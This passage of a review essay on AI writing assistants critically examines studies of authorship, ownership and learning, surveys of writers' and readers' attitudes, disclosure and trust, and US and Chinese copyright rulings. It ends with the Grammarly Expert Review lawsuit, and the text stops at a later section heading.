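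| Cover letter, suggestions from "Emma" | 4.35 | 5.22 |

Style matching made a large difference to the cover letters and a much smaller one to the proposals. Perhaps people care more about sounding like themselves when the text is about them. People with style matching also used about five percentage points more AI text, so more AI wording doesn't always go with less ownership.

The style itself may not have caused the improvement. Only the people in the style-matching group had handed over their writing, and knowing this may have made the suggestions feel more like their own. Draxler and colleagues had controlled for such beliefs in their first experiment by telling everyone that GPT-3 had adapted to their writing, when it had done so for only half. Real adaptation made no detectable difference to ownership, but with 15 people in each half, the experiment could easily have missed one.

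### Designs meant to preserve authorship

Zhang and colleagues recommend five design patterns for writing assistants. Their editor used all five, but the experiment tested some much better than others.

| Pattern | How the editor applied it | What the experiment tested |
|---|---|---|
| Help on request | Suggestions appeared only when the writer clicked a button | Nothing, since all assisted texts had it |
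| Short suggestions | The model wrote one sentence at a time | Nothing, since all assisted texts had it |
| The writer's own voice | Suggestions imitated a writing sample | Half the participants, chosen at random, had it |
| A coach instead of an author | "Emma" was supposed to improve style and tone | Only cover letters had it, so the type of text could explain any difference |
| A visible source | Suggestions stayed gray until the writer accepted them | Nothing, since all assisted texts had it |

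Although called a coach, Emma also did little coaching. The hidden prompt instructed the model to continue the letter with exactly one sentence and not to explain anything, as did the prompt for ordinary suggestions. The experiment therefore can't show whether a coach that comments on a draft and leaves the rewriting to the writer would preserve ownership.

Writers may feel more ownership of a text if they contribute more to it, since a person who explains what a letter should say has already made some of the decisions about it. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Joshi and Vogel (2025) in which longer prompts partly made up for the loss of ownership.

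Christenson, de Langis and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior*, gave 24 students either no chatbot, one they could ask three times, or one they could use freely. Five of the eight students with limited access would have submitted their essay as independent work, compared with two of the eight with unlimited access. If the type of access made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about 31 percent of the time. The limited chatbot also had instructions to give short, general guidance, so the two groups differed in the kind of help they received as well as the amount.

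Students with unlimited access to a chatbot took an average of 30.4 minutes, compared with 22.5 for students without one, and the graders found no clear difference in quality.

### A game that forbids AI wording

*Nonslop* (Edwards and Togelius, 2026) uses a browser game to study when people decline AI wording. Players answer prompts, such as describing the sky or inventing a holiday, while a small language model suggests the next word, which the rules forbid them to use. The easy version gives a visible penalty for using a suggested word, and the hard version blocks the word.

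The 74 players submitted 214 answers, 73.8 percent of which contained no attempt to use a suggested word. Attempts averaged 0.79 per answer when the prompt asked for an explanation and 0.12 when it asked for something creative. Edwards and Togelius suggest that people see less value in AI wording when drawing on their own imagination or experience. They also suspect that people accept so many suggestions in commercial products partly because the products make it easy.

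The game can't establish either point. Players avoided the suggestions because the rules told them to, so their behavior is weak evidence of what they would choose freely. An "attempt" may also be an accident, where a player happens to type the suggested word. These accidents are probably more common in explanations, where the next word is often easier to predict. Running the game with the suggestions hidden would show how many matches occur by chance.

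### Brain recordings and memory of one's own essay

In the most widely discussed experiment on writing with AI, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) divided 54 people into three groups of 18. One group wrote essays with ChatGPT, one with a search engine and one with no tools. Each group kept the same method for three sessions. Eighteen people then returned for a fourth session, in which those from the ChatGPT group wrote without tools and those from the no-tools group used ChatGPT. The four sessions took place over four months.

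Participants wore electrodes on their scalps that recorded the brain's electrical activity, a method called electroencephalography (EEG). The researchers measured connectivity, or how strongly the signals at different electrodes were related. Connectivity was strongest overall in the no-tools group, weaker in the search group and weakest in the ChatGPT group. Participants' feelings of ownership over their essays followed the same order. ChatGPT users also had trouble quoting from essays they had finished minutes before.

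In the fourth session, former ChatGPT users had reduced connectivity in the alpha and beta frequency bands while they wrote without help. Kosmyna and colleagues took this as a sign that these writers were less engaged. But they were writing without tools for the first time in the study, while the no-tools group had already done so three times. A lack of recent practice could produce the same result as harm from ChatGPT. The session also had no group that kept its original method, so it couldn't show how much people change simply by coming back a fourth time.

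### Criticism of the experiment

In their comment on the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that it would have needed about 159 people for a 95 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized difference between the groups, or about 100 for the more usual 80 percent chance. The study's 54 participants gave it roughly an even chance. A small study can detect a large effect, but it tends to exaggerate the effects it finds. The fourth session was smaller still, and some comparisons of essays on a particular topic relied on only two to four essays per group.

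The EEG results are also hard to check. Kosmyna and colleagues ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on pairs of electrodes and, according to Stanković and colleagues, didn't adequately explain how they chose the pairs or corrected for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests would produce about 50 significant results even if there were no real differences. Lower connectivity also doesn't necessarily mean less thinking, since it can reflect a change in attention, strategy or motivation.

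The finding about quotation is easier to understand and less surprising, because people who paste in a paragraph never had to compose its sentences. Stanković and colleagues point out that remembering an exact sentence is a poor test of learning, and that the researchers asked participants about their arguments but didn't report the results. The search group quoted as well as the no-tools group, which doesn't fit the idea that memory gets worse with each increase in outside help.

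The study contradicts itself about memory in the fourth session. According to one passage, former ChatGPT users quoted their essays more accurately than the people who had switched to ChatGPT, but according to the discussion, they quoted them less accurately. This matters because only the fourth session could show an effect on memory after people stop using ChatGPT.

### What "cognitive debt" means

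Kosmyna and colleagues called the downside of using ChatGPT "cognitive debt". On their website, also called *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, they describe the study as preliminary and warn that its findings may not apply to other tasks. Others have used the term with more confidence. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a paper about programming with AI, defines cognitive debt as a measurable erosion of recall, comprehension and ownership, and says that experiments on writing have demonstrated it.

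The experiment supports part of that definition. While using ChatGPT, people felt less ownership of their essays, remembered less of the wording, and had different brain activity from people writing alone. The experiment didn't show that they understood their subject less well, that their ability to write had declined, or that any harm built up from one session to the next, as the word "debt" implies.

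### Tests of skill without the assistant

In experiments by Lira and colleagues (2025), by contrast, people who practiced writing with AI examples wrote better afterward without help. An example written for the task can show a learner what a good text looks like, much as a model letter in a textbook does.

Most of the evidence that AI harms skill comes from tasks other than writing. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) had people solve logic puzzles before, during and after a period in which they could ask an AI for help. People asked more often when the researchers lowered the cost of a request. Those who asked for help did worse once it was gone, and their results with AI had overstated their ability. People who did more of the reasoning themselves improved more.

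However, people chose whether to ask for help, and those who were struggling may have asked more. Wu and colleagues adjusted statistically for differences in initial ability. A stronger test would compare the later results of everyone offered cheap help with those of everyone offered expensive help.

The longest-running evidence comes from a different kind of schoolwork. *PAUSE* (2026) describes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the problems that AI could easily solve, and they later did worse on supervised tests of what they remembered. This wasn't an experiment, so other changes in those years may have contributed, but the supervised tests measured what students could do alone.

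These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. Kosmyna and colleagues mostly observed people while they had ChatGPT, whereas Lira and colleagues tested people's writing once they no longer had the AI. Performance during practice can overstate or understate learning. *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) cites research in which harder practice lowered people's performance at first but helped them remember more later. Both a good essay written with an assistant and low effort during one session are therefore weak evidence of whether the assistant helped or harmed the writer's learning.

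The kind of help probably matters too, and the more important difference may be whether AI text replaces the learner's own attempt or gives them something to learn from before the next one. The difference between text and feedback doesn't explain the results by itself, because the AI examples that helped Lira's participants were text. Some designers avoid the risk of replacing the learner's attempt by withholding text altogether. *Prober.ai* (2026) describes a tool for argumentative writing that gives feedback through questions and does not write or rewrite any of the user's text.

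Writing first is a plausible safeguard, but there is little evidence for it. In the fourth session of Kosmyna's experiment, people who switched to ChatGPT after three sessions of unaided writing reportedly remembered their essays well, but they were also writing about topics they had seen before. In the pilot by Christenson and colleagues, most students in every group began by writing on their own, so the order can't explain the differences between groups.

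A school or university could test both ideas in one trial. It would randomly assign students to get help either from the start or only after writing a draft, and in each case to receive either finished text or comments. Several weeks later, everyone would write a new essay without AI. With about 350 students, the trial would have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations from either the timing or the kind of help.

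## Surveys and interviews with writers and readers

In most of the experiments, researchers chose the task and the assistant, and the participants rarely had a reputation or a client to lose. Surveys and interviews cover what people do with AI in their own work, and why some refuse to use it. Their results depend on people's memory and honesty, and on who chooses to answer.

### How many professional writers use AI

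For *AI and the Writing Profession*, Bernoff (2025) surveyed 1,190 writing professionals, such as journalists, marketers and ghostwriters, and 291 fiction authors in August and September 2025. The agency Gotham Ghostwriters paid for the survey and recruited people through its own network and those of writers' associations, newsletters and publishers. The main question was how often people used AI tools "for writing, editing, or research" in their work. Sixty-one percent of the professionals and 42 percent of the fiction authors answered at least "sometimes." The share was 73 percent among marketing writers, 44 percent among journalists and 33 percent among copy editors.

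The wording of a survey question about AI use can change the answer a great deal. The Reuters Institute's *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms* is based on answers from 1,004 journalists in late 2024, out of 18,263 chosen at random from a media database and invited to take part. When asked in general how often they worked with AI, 36 percent said never. When asked about 31 specific tasks, including transcription and grammar checking, only 16 percent said they had never used AI for any of them. The share who used it at least weekly was 34 percent on the first question and 56 percent on the second. Many journalists probably didn't think of a transcription program as AI until they saw transcription on the list.

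Novelists seem to use AI less. In the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*, a third of 258 published novelists used it, mainly for tasks they didn't consider creative.

Pollsters ask the American public different questions about writing with AI. YouGov's *Who uses AI to write?* reports that the share of Americans who never use AI to write fell from 60 to 51 percent in the year after August 2025. But in March 2026, only 28 percent told Quinnipiac University (2026) that they had used AI for "writing something for them". Someone who only asks a chatbot to fix sentences could truthfully say that they use AI to write but have never had it write something for them.

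### What writers hand over and what they keep

Bernoff gave the professionals who used AI a list of 20 tasks. The table shows how many did some of these at least sometimes.

| Task | All professionals using AI | Marketing writers using AI | Journalists using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting titles or headings | 72% | 86% | 76% |
| Brainstorming | 68% | 77% | 56% |
| Finding a word or phrase | 68% | 71% | 54% |
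| Generating text that the writer then edits | 63% | 71% | 48% |
| Making an outline | 58% | 68% | 41% |
| Finding flaws in the writer's text | 51% | 56% | 44% |
| Generating text published without significant editing | 7% | 8% | 9% |

About 4 percent of all writing professionals have published AI-generated text. At one point the report gives this share as 7 percent, but only AI users answered the question. With the same correction, about 38 percent of all professionals have AI generate text and then edit it, and some of them may have published text that is still mostly the model's. Respondents decided for themselves what counted as "significant" editing.

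Marketers gave similar answers in a survey of about 300 people by Ahrefs, which sells marketing software. Rijo (2026) reports in *Ahrefs finds 7% of AI-using marketers publish mostly unedited AI content* that only 3 percent trusted AI text without human review, although 24 percent rated it above human writing. In Noy and Zhang's experiment, by contrast, many of the people offered ChatGPT said they had submitted its first answer unedited. Their names weren't going on the text, which may explain much of the difference.

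Among the British journalists, 49 percent used AI at least monthly for transcription or captions, 30 percent for grammar or copy-editing, and 10 percent for first drafts of articles. Story research ranked fourth among the journalists' own uses but eighth among the uses they had noticed at their news outlet, and the Reuters Institute suggests that some are uncomfortable telling colleagues they use AI.

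These surveys record what writers do with AI, which is only indirect evidence of what they refuse to delegate. The Authors Guild (2026), an American writers' organization, accepts AI as a tool but urges writers to write the words themselves and to rewrite any generated text in their own voice. It says that someone who only enters one prompt after another shouldn't present themselves as a writer.

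### Income, and what writers say about AI

Of the 806 freelancers and small-agency workers in Bernoff's survey, 40 percent said AI had reduced their income, 7 percent said it had raised it, and the rest saw no change. Among the heaviest users, 31 percent reported a loss and 25 percent a gain, compared with 44 percent and 1 percent among people who didn't use AI.

The heaviest users in the whole survey also had a median income of $120,100, 64 percent above that of nonusers. Bernoff advises writers who use AI less to take advantage of the opportunities it seems to create. However, marketing writers use AI much more than copy editors and journalists do, so the gap may partly reflect differences in pay between professions. A comparison within each profession would be more informative. Income also didn't rise steadily with use, since the lightest users earned slightly more than the moderate ones.

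In the Cambridge survey, 39 percent of novelists said AI had already reduced their income, for example because they had lost other work that supports their novels. Novelists can see that their income has fallen, but they may not know whether AI was the cause. About half (51 percent) predicted that AI was likely to replace their fiction entirely.

Writers who like AI often say it helps them get started or keep up with their own ideas. A technical writer in Bernoff's survey valued it for overcoming "blank screen syndrome". One novelist, who has ideas for at least 60 books and could write only one a year at a human pace, wants to share them "before I die". A speechwriter who never uses AI called it a "sociopathic plagiarism machine". Some who use AI also object to it, including a copy editor who complained that "it removes the human authorial voice". A medical writer who uses it every day has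 to "meticulously check everything it produces".

Survey respondents who viewed AI more favorably also tended to use it more, with a strong correlation of 0.7. People may use AI more because they like it, or they may come to like it by using it. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations because it was given to each person only once.

### Writers with particular needs

People who find written English difficult may use an assistant to write emails they would otherwise avoid, but they may also have the most trouble checking its work. In *Towards Explainable AI Writing Assistants for Non-native English Speakers*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023) interviewed 15 people who used AI to paraphrase English. The participants struggled to judge the paraphrases, largely because the tools didn't explain the changes.

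In *LaMPost* (Goodman, Buehler and colleagues, 2022), 19 dyslexic adults tried an email program designed for dyslexic writers. It could suggest changes, rewrite a selected passage or write a subject line. The last two features were popular, but the researchers concluded that the model might not be accurate enough for these users. Participants felt just as able to express themselves when they knew the suggestions came from AI. The study was small and used a model far weaker than today's. Newer models make fewer mistakes, though mistakes are harder to spot in fluent text.

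Röttger and colleagues found that AI made readers think writers were better educated and more likely to be native English speakers. A job applicant who faces prejudice over their English may welcome this distortion. But readers also learn less about how the person actually writes, and some people consider their way of writing part of who they are.

In *Should AI Mimic People?*, Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) studied how 13 Black Americans viewed AI writing tools. Most participants were graduates, and all were recruited through social media, group chats and university channels. Many valued AI for making their writing sound more professional, but they complained that it "corrected" names and African American English expressions. African American English is a variety of English with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak. One participant said "it wasn't built for us" and expected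 a tool to change "fleek", slang for "perfect", to "flake".

Participants spent three minutes writing gossip to a friend in their natural style, and ChatGPT then continued the message in an imitation of that style. One participant gave it an "A for effort". Another found it "almost disrespectful" and compared it to dialogue from 1970s films, which suggests that an assistant that always imitated its users would offend some of them. Others wanted AI to be able to write African American English and would be excluded if it never did.

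A larger survey suggests letting the writer choose. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) recruited 104 Black Americans through an online research platform and asked which variety of English AI should use in seven situations. The options were mainstream English, African American English, automatic adaptation to the user, an option to switch, and no preference. People tended to prefer mainstream English for completing emails but were more open to automatic adaptation for text messages.

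Sandoval and colleagues also had 228 Black Americans rate passages without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. Participants rated whether each passage contained features of African American English on a scale from −2 to 2. GPT-4o-mini's continuations of interviews scored 1.18, and the real speakers' words scored 0.18. Participants generally didn't find the model's text mocking or offensive, but it may have exaggerated the dialect. The models also had real examples to imitate, while ChatGPT in the smaller study had only the participant's own message.

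People may want different things from an assistant that speaks to them than from one that writes for them. In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) gave 498 speakers of African American English suggested answers to questions about videos. Participants trusted the suggestions slightly more, and accepted them slightly more often, when they were in standard English rather than African American English. Some commented that the African American English version was unnatural or disrespectful. This result doesn't show whether the same people would want their own text messages in standard English.

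### What readers say they want

In February 2026, YouGov polled 2,014 British adults online about news. Seventy-two percent said they would be less likely to read an article if a language model had written part of it, and 3 percent said they would be more likely. Most also wanted journalists to disclose AI use, but support for disclosure depended on what the AI had done.

| Use of AI | Share who want journalists to disclose it |
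|---|---|
| Writing a news article with no human editor | 91% |
| Writing a news article with a human editor | 80% |
| Summarizing articles | 71% |
| Generating ideas for articles | 60% |
| Proofreading | 49% |

*Human Triumph* (McCormick, 2025), written for a newspaper trade association, cites an Ipsos poll in which 74 percent preferred people to create their online news. The question didn't distinguish an article that AI had written from one it had proofread, so the poll can't show whether opinions differed between the two.

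Fiction readers are biased against stories they believe AI wrote and find them less authentic and less enjoyable, according to the University of Michigan's *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* (2026).

People seem to care about the effort that goes into personal messages. In *Artificial Intelligence and Perceived Effort in Relationship Maintenance*, Liu, Kang and Wei (2023) asked 208 adults to imagine writing to a friend and receiving a reply. People were less satisfied with the friendship if they learned that AI had helped with the reply, but they also disliked the friend getting help from another person. Because the friend was imaginary, the study is weak evidence of how people would react to a real friend, whose other kindnesses would also count.

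### How much trust disclosure costs

*The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which participants judged people such as professors, supervisors and analysts. Participants consistently trusted those who disclosed using AI less than those who didn't. Disclosure lowered trust by about 16 percent for a professor who used AI in grading and by about 20 percent for a graphic designer. Rewording the disclosure or making it mandatory didn't remove the effect. It was weaker, but still present, among participants who liked technology.

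The researchers explain the loss in terms of legitimacy, meaning that people see AI use as a departure from the accepted way of doing the job. If they are right, the loss could shrink as AI use becomes normal. Participants were also judging strangers they knew little else about, so one sentence about AI may have affected their judgment more than it would between colleagues. Grading and graphic design aren't writing, so the percentages may not apply to an email or a report.

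Trust fell more when someone else exposed a writer's AI use than when the writer disclosed it. Still, hiding it can be the better way to keep trust. Suppose that disclosure lowers trust in a writer by 10 points and exposure lowers it by 15. A writer who cares only about trust does better by staying silent if the chance of exposure is below 10/15, or about 67 percent. For a lightly edited email, the chance is probably far lower.

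Suspicion of AI use can alone damage a writer's career. *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing* (Friedman, 2026) describes an author whose agent dropped them after a British publisher ran the manuscript through Pangram, an AI detector. The author showed 11 drafts, character notes and plotting plans, but remained under suspicion. Friedman argues that such documents prove little, because a writer can use AI throughout revision. An author who used no AI would therefore also struggle to prove it.

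### Why answers differ from behavior

In surveys, readers say they would avoid AI text, but in several blind comparisons they preferred it. These results are compatible because the survey questions identify the text as AI-written and the blind tests don't. Without a label, readers can't easily avoid AI text. Only 35 percent of the British adults surveyed thought they could spot an article partly written by AI.

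Writers' answers about disclosure depend on whether a rule would apply to them. In Bernoff's survey, 91 percent of nonusers but only 25 percent of the heaviest users thought that content made with AI's help should always carry a label. In *Half of adults admit they would publish work created mainly by AI*, Cawley (2026) reports that these adults would not disclose the AI's role but believed others should. This is inconsistent, but it makes sense if readers punish disclosure. In another poll by YouGov, 11 percent of Americans said they had submitted AI-produced work as their own. The true figure may be higher, since some people won't admit it even in a survey.

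Surveys can also mislead because of who answers them. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 writers use AI. If 10 percent of the users and 5 percent of the nonusers fill in a survey about AI, 40 users and 30 nonusers will respond. In that case, 57 percent of the responses would come from AI users, when the true share is 40 percent. Inviting 100,000 writers would give the same wrong answer with a smaller margin of error. The bias can also go the other way if writers who are angry about AI are the most eager to respond.

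Bernoff acknowledges that the sample wasn't random, but the report still calls its data "dependable". The figures are more useful for comparing tasks than for estimating how many writers use AI, though even the comparison may be skewed if heavy users do different tasks. Inviting people at random reduces this problem but doesn't solve it. At least 5.5 percent of the invited British journalists ended up in the final sample, and the researchers suspect that it contained too many men partly because men are more interested in AI.

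Gotham Ghostwriters is now running a second survey, *AI and the Writing Profession Survey 2026* (2026), to measure how attitudes have changed since 2025. Results are due in early 2027. The researchers would need to question some of the same writers again to distinguish a change in attitudes from a change in who answered.

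## Arguments, copyright rulings and disputes about who the author is

The writers in Bernoff's survey disagreed about when a text needs an AI label, partly because people have different ideas of what makes someone an author. Before language models, the person who composed a text usually also approved it and took the blame for its mistakes. Now an assistant can compose the text while a person approves it and takes the blame, so courts, publishers and readers have to decide which of these roles matters for authorship.

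### Three accounts of authorship

The author could be whoever chooses and approves the words, whoever works out the sentences, or whoever is responsible if the text turns out to be false or copied. The table applies each account to three texts.

| Text | Who chose and approved the words | Who produced them | Who answers for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A letter that an assistant proofread | The sender | The sender, apart from the corrections | The sender |
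| A report that an assistant drafted from an employee's bullet points | The employee, if they read it carefully | Mostly the model | The employee and the employer |
| A novel that an assistant generated from a short request | The user, if they read it and could have rejected any of it | The model | Whoever publishes it |

The sender is the letter's author under all three accounts, which may be why few people object to proofreading. The accounts differ on who authored the report and the novel.

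None of these accounts fits every case. A magazine editor approves every sentence of an article without becoming its author. A politician who reads out a speechwriter's promise has still made the promise, even though someone else chose the words. A newspaper's owner may have to pay damages for a false story that the owner didn't write. Approval can also mean very little, as in the experiments by Röttger and colleagues, where many people approved AI paragraphs that made their opinions seem more extreme.

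The best account of authorship probably depends on why someone wants to know. A teacher needs to know who produced an essay, because the essay is supposed to show what the student can do. A client who pays for a report mainly needs someone to answer for it, as Deloitte had to in Australia. Someone reading a letter of condolence may care about all three.

### Whether using AI replaces communication

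Robbins and Blundell (2025), in *Losing Our Voice*, argue that people who use AI to communicate are replacing communication with something else. In their view, words communicate the desires, emotions and opinions of the person using them, and a language model has none to communicate. They compare this to a partner who sends their mother to apologize because she is better at it. That wouldn't count as the partner's apology, though the mother might at least be sorry for how she raised her child, whereas a model can't be sorry for anything. Robbins and Blundell add that better models won't help, because their objection is about what communication is, not how good the text is.

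They also deny that a model can be a co-author, because they think a co-author must be able to take responsibility for the work, have their own goals and be free to leave the project.

The best reply is that the person using the model can be the one communicating. Someone who picks a printed birthday card and signs it is sending good wishes, even though the card has no feelings. Similarly, someone who knows exactly what they are sorry for can have a model put it into words, then check that the result says what they mean. The apology still expresses their own regret, even if the model chose most of the wording.

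Robbins and Blundell concede part of this, accepting that a person can transform AI output enough for it to count as human expression, depending on how many and what kinds of choices the person left to the model. Their argument is therefore strongest when the model supplies the content. If someone types "write an apology to Sam" and sends the result, the regrets it expresses come from the model. The model supplies much less of the content if the sender first lists what they did and how they will make up for it.

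The comparison with a birthday card is imperfect because people can see that a stranger wrote a card's verse, but they usually can't tell that an AI wrote an apology. The sender could mention the AI, but the apology may then seem to have taken little effort, and effort is part of what people value in an apology.

### What US copyright protects

Copyright gives authors the exclusive right to copy and sell their text. In the United States, this right begins as soon as they write it down, but registration helps American owners enforce the right in court. The U.S. Copyright Office, which handles registration, set out its position on AI in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (January 2025).

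The US Copyright Office concluded that copyright covers only what a human has expressed. Using AI as an aid doesn't reduce the protection. Writers might use it to brainstorm, refine a plot or edit, according to Writer Beware's *Generative AI and Copyrightability* (2025). But a prompt alone doesn't make the user the author of the output, because it gives the user too little control over the wording. The office based this conclusion on the technology generally available at the time and left room to revise it.

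A person who uses generated text can still hold the copyright in any of their own writing that remains recognizable in the output, in their creative changes to the output, and in a creative selection or arrangement of it. The US Copyright Office had already applied this approach to *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book with text written by a person and pictures generated by Midjourney. It registered the text and the arrangement of text and pictures, but not the pictures.

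Under these rules, copyright fully protects the proofread letter. In the report, it protects the employee's own phrases and creative edits but not the model's sentences, and nobody can own the facts. Someone who generates a novel from a one-line request can sell it but can't stop others from copying it. If they generated 200 scenes, chose 40 and put them in an original order, they might own the selection and the order, but anyone could still reprint a single scene.

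Copyright protects expression and not ideas, so a writer who takes a premise from a chatbot but writes every sentence owns the text, while one who invents the premise and has the chatbot write every sentence does not. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, a human plan did a lot to keep AI-written stories from resembling one another. A writer's plan can therefore matter a great deal to a story but count for little under copyright law.

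### Thaler and Allen

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register the copyright for a picture that he said a program called the Creativity Machine had made without human help. He named the machine as the author, and the US Copyright Office refused. In March 2025, a federal appeals court agreed with the office. It pointed out that many parts of the Copyright Act make sense only for people. For example, copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and the author's widow or widower can inherit certain rights.

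The Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal on March 2, 2026 (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). That ended the case but didn't make the appeals court's decision a national precedent. The justices could still take up the question in a later case (Morgan Lewis, 2026, *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted*). Thaler's case also involved no human contribution, so it offers little guidance to someone who has spent a month revising a generated draft.

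*Allen v. Perlmutter* is closer to that situation. Jason Allen made a picture with Midjourney, altered it in Photoshop and won first prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. The Copyright Office was willing to register his alterations but not the picture Midjourney had generated, and he refused to exclude the generated picture from his claim.

Allen, who revised and entered prompts at least 624 times, compares Midjourney to a camera. The Supreme Court accepted in the 19th century that a photographer can be an author, even though a machine forms the picture. The government replies in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the photographer in that case had posed the subject, chosen the costume and arranged the light. It compares Allen to an art collector who gives an artist general directions and turns down several attempts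 before accepting one. The artist is still the author of the painting the collector accepts.

The brief gives examples of how little a prompt controls. When someone asked Midjourney for a happy white bunny with low ears, it made four different rabbits, several with high ears and one with an ear missing. Someone who asks a language model for a poem about copyright in Shakespeare's style leaves the rhymes, structure and wording to the model. The government argues that the 624 attempts count against Allen, because someone who controlled the picture wouldn't have had to keep trying.

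That last argument isn't entirely convincing, since a wildlife photographer may also take 600 pictures to get a good one. But the photographer chooses the position, lens and moment for each picture, while Allen could only accept or reject what Midjourney produced.

Writers have more control than that, because they can ask an assistant to change a single sentence or change it themselves. The government acknowledges that Allen's case doesn't concern newer image generators that allow step-by-step editing. According to Sidley's *U.S. Copyright Office Issues Report on Artificial Intelligence and Copyrightability*, the office thinks that work made with such tools should qualify for copyright if the user controls individual creative elements and the changes are original enough. A defeat for Allen would therefore not settle whether copyright protects a chapter that a novelist revised line by line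 with a chatbot.

As of June 2026, Law360 listed filings from both sides in *Allen v. Perlmutter* but no ruling. Even a ruling for the Copyright Office might be narrow. Because courts defer to an agency's findings of fact, the judge could decide only that the office's view of how Midjourney worked in 2022 was reasonable.

A Chinese court has given more weight to a user's choices than the US Copyright Office does. In November 2023, the Beijing Internet Court ruled that a user named Li was the author of a picture of a young woman made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. Li had written prompts, set technical parameters and adjusted both after seeing early results, and the court decided that these choices reflected Li's own judgment. It ordered a blogger who had reused the picture to pay 500 yuan. The US office would probably treat most of these choices as ideas or instructions. The Beijing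 decision doesn't bind other Chinese courts, and it concerns a picture, so neither country has a clear answer yet for prose.

### Rules for journals, books and prizes

Academic journals decide who counts as an author mostly by who can take responsibility for the work. Robbins and Blundell point out that journals, including the one that published their article, don't accept AI as an author because it can't be accountable. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose criteria many medical journals use, also requires each author to contribute substantially to the research and to draft or critically review the text, and it asks authors to disclose help from AI. A scientist can therefore have a model draft much of a paper and still be its author if they did the research, checked the text and disclosed the help.

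Amazon's rules for self-published books depend more on who produced the words. Authors must tell Amazon if AI generated any of the text, even if they edited it heavily. They don't have to mention AI if they wrote the text themselves and only used AI to improve it. The report drafted from bullet points would count as generated under this rule, however carefully the employee had revised it.

Literary prizes have taken opposite positions. Rie Kudan won the Akutagawa Prize, one of Japan's most prestigious literary awards, for a novel in which about 5 percent of the text came word for word from ChatGPT. In December 2025, the organization behind the Nebula Awards for science fiction and fantasy proposed letting voters decide how to weigh a writer's disclosed AI use. After many writers protested, it instead excluded any work written even partly by a language model.

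These rules depend on writers telling the truth, and many appear not to disclose AI use. The American Association for Cancer Research ran the detector Pangram on manuscripts submitted to its journals. Fewer than a quarter of the authors whose abstracts Pangram flagged had disclosed using AI, although the journals required disclosure. Some of the flags may have been wrong, and some authors may have thought they didn't need to disclose using AI to polish their English.

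Since March 2023, the U.S. Copyright Office has required applicants to disclose any AI-generated material that is more than trivial. It examines about half a million applications a year and, by January 2026, had registered thousands of works made with AI, probably less than 1 percent of the applications in that period. Many of the other applicants may have used no AI, or used it only in ways they don't have to disclose. But the office relies largely on what applicants tell it, so the number could also be low because many don't disclose AI-generated material when they should.

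Publishers also have a commercial reason to ask about AI. When they buy a novel, they are largely paying for the exclusive right to print its words, and in the United States they may not get that right for a generated passage.

### Expert Review and the use of real names

Most disputes about authorship involve people who take credit for a machine's words. Grammarly's Expert Review feature instead put real people's names on advice they had never given.

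Grammarly launched the feature for paying customers in August 2025. *Class Action Complaint* (Angwin, 2026) describes how it worked. After a user submitted a draft, the program displayed a message that it was "finding experts to review your piece", and then that it was applying the ideas of a named person, such as the novelist Stephen King, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson or the investigative journalist Julia Angwin. Short comments such as "Lead with personal stake" or "Sharpen the opening" then appeared beside particular passages, with the expert's name. Clicking a comment brought up a longer suggestion, which Grammarly described as inspired by the expert. The user could then press a button to insert an example into the draft, so a student could hand in a sentence written by a model on advice supposedly from Angwin.

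Grammarly had not asked Angwin, who learned about the feature from another journalist's article, published on March 9, 2026. Angwin objected to losing control of a name that had taken decades to build, and to being associated with advice that might be wrong. For example, a student who followed the advice and got a bad grade might blame Angwin.

On March 11, Grammarly's parent company, Superhuman, announced it was disabling the feature. Its chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, acknowledged "valid critical feedback" from experts who felt the program misrepresented their voices, according to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics' identities* (2026). Angwin sued the same day, seeking to represent everyone in the United States whose name the feature used without consent (*Angwin v. Superhuman*). Angwin estimates that this group includes hundreds of people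 or more.

Angwin's case against Grammarly concerns the right of publicity, which covers the commercial use of someone's identity, rather than copyright, which covers the copying of creative work (Schneider, 2026, *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue*). Angwin can therefore win without showing that Grammarly copied any text. She relies on New York and California law, and New York law requires written consent before a company uses a living person's name for advertising or trade.

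Mehrotra apologized for the feature but called the legal claims "without merit". He said that few people had used it and that the company had announced it would withdraw the feature before Angwin filed the suit. These points may affect how much the company would have to pay, but they don't show that it was entitled to use the names for seven months. Superhuman also maintains that the suggestions were only inspired by the experts' published work. John Kaag, a philosophy professor, told Times Higher Education that this was "just garbage", because the names were there to make the advice more credible. Kaag has an interest in the matter because he built a chatbot for a company that pays scholars for original commentary, though that arrangement also shows that a company can ask experts first.

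According to Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (2025), the same federal court in New York let similar claims under the state's publicity law go ahead in July 2025 against Lovo, a company accused of imitating people's voices with AI. The court dismissed the copyright claims over the imitations because they were new recordings. The decision helps Angwin, since the publicity law covers names as well as voices. But the court didn't find Lovo liable, and Superhuman may have defenses that Lovo didn't, such as a free-speech right to refer to published authors. Law360's *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026) listed no ruling as of June 2026.

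### A withdrawn novel and false accusations

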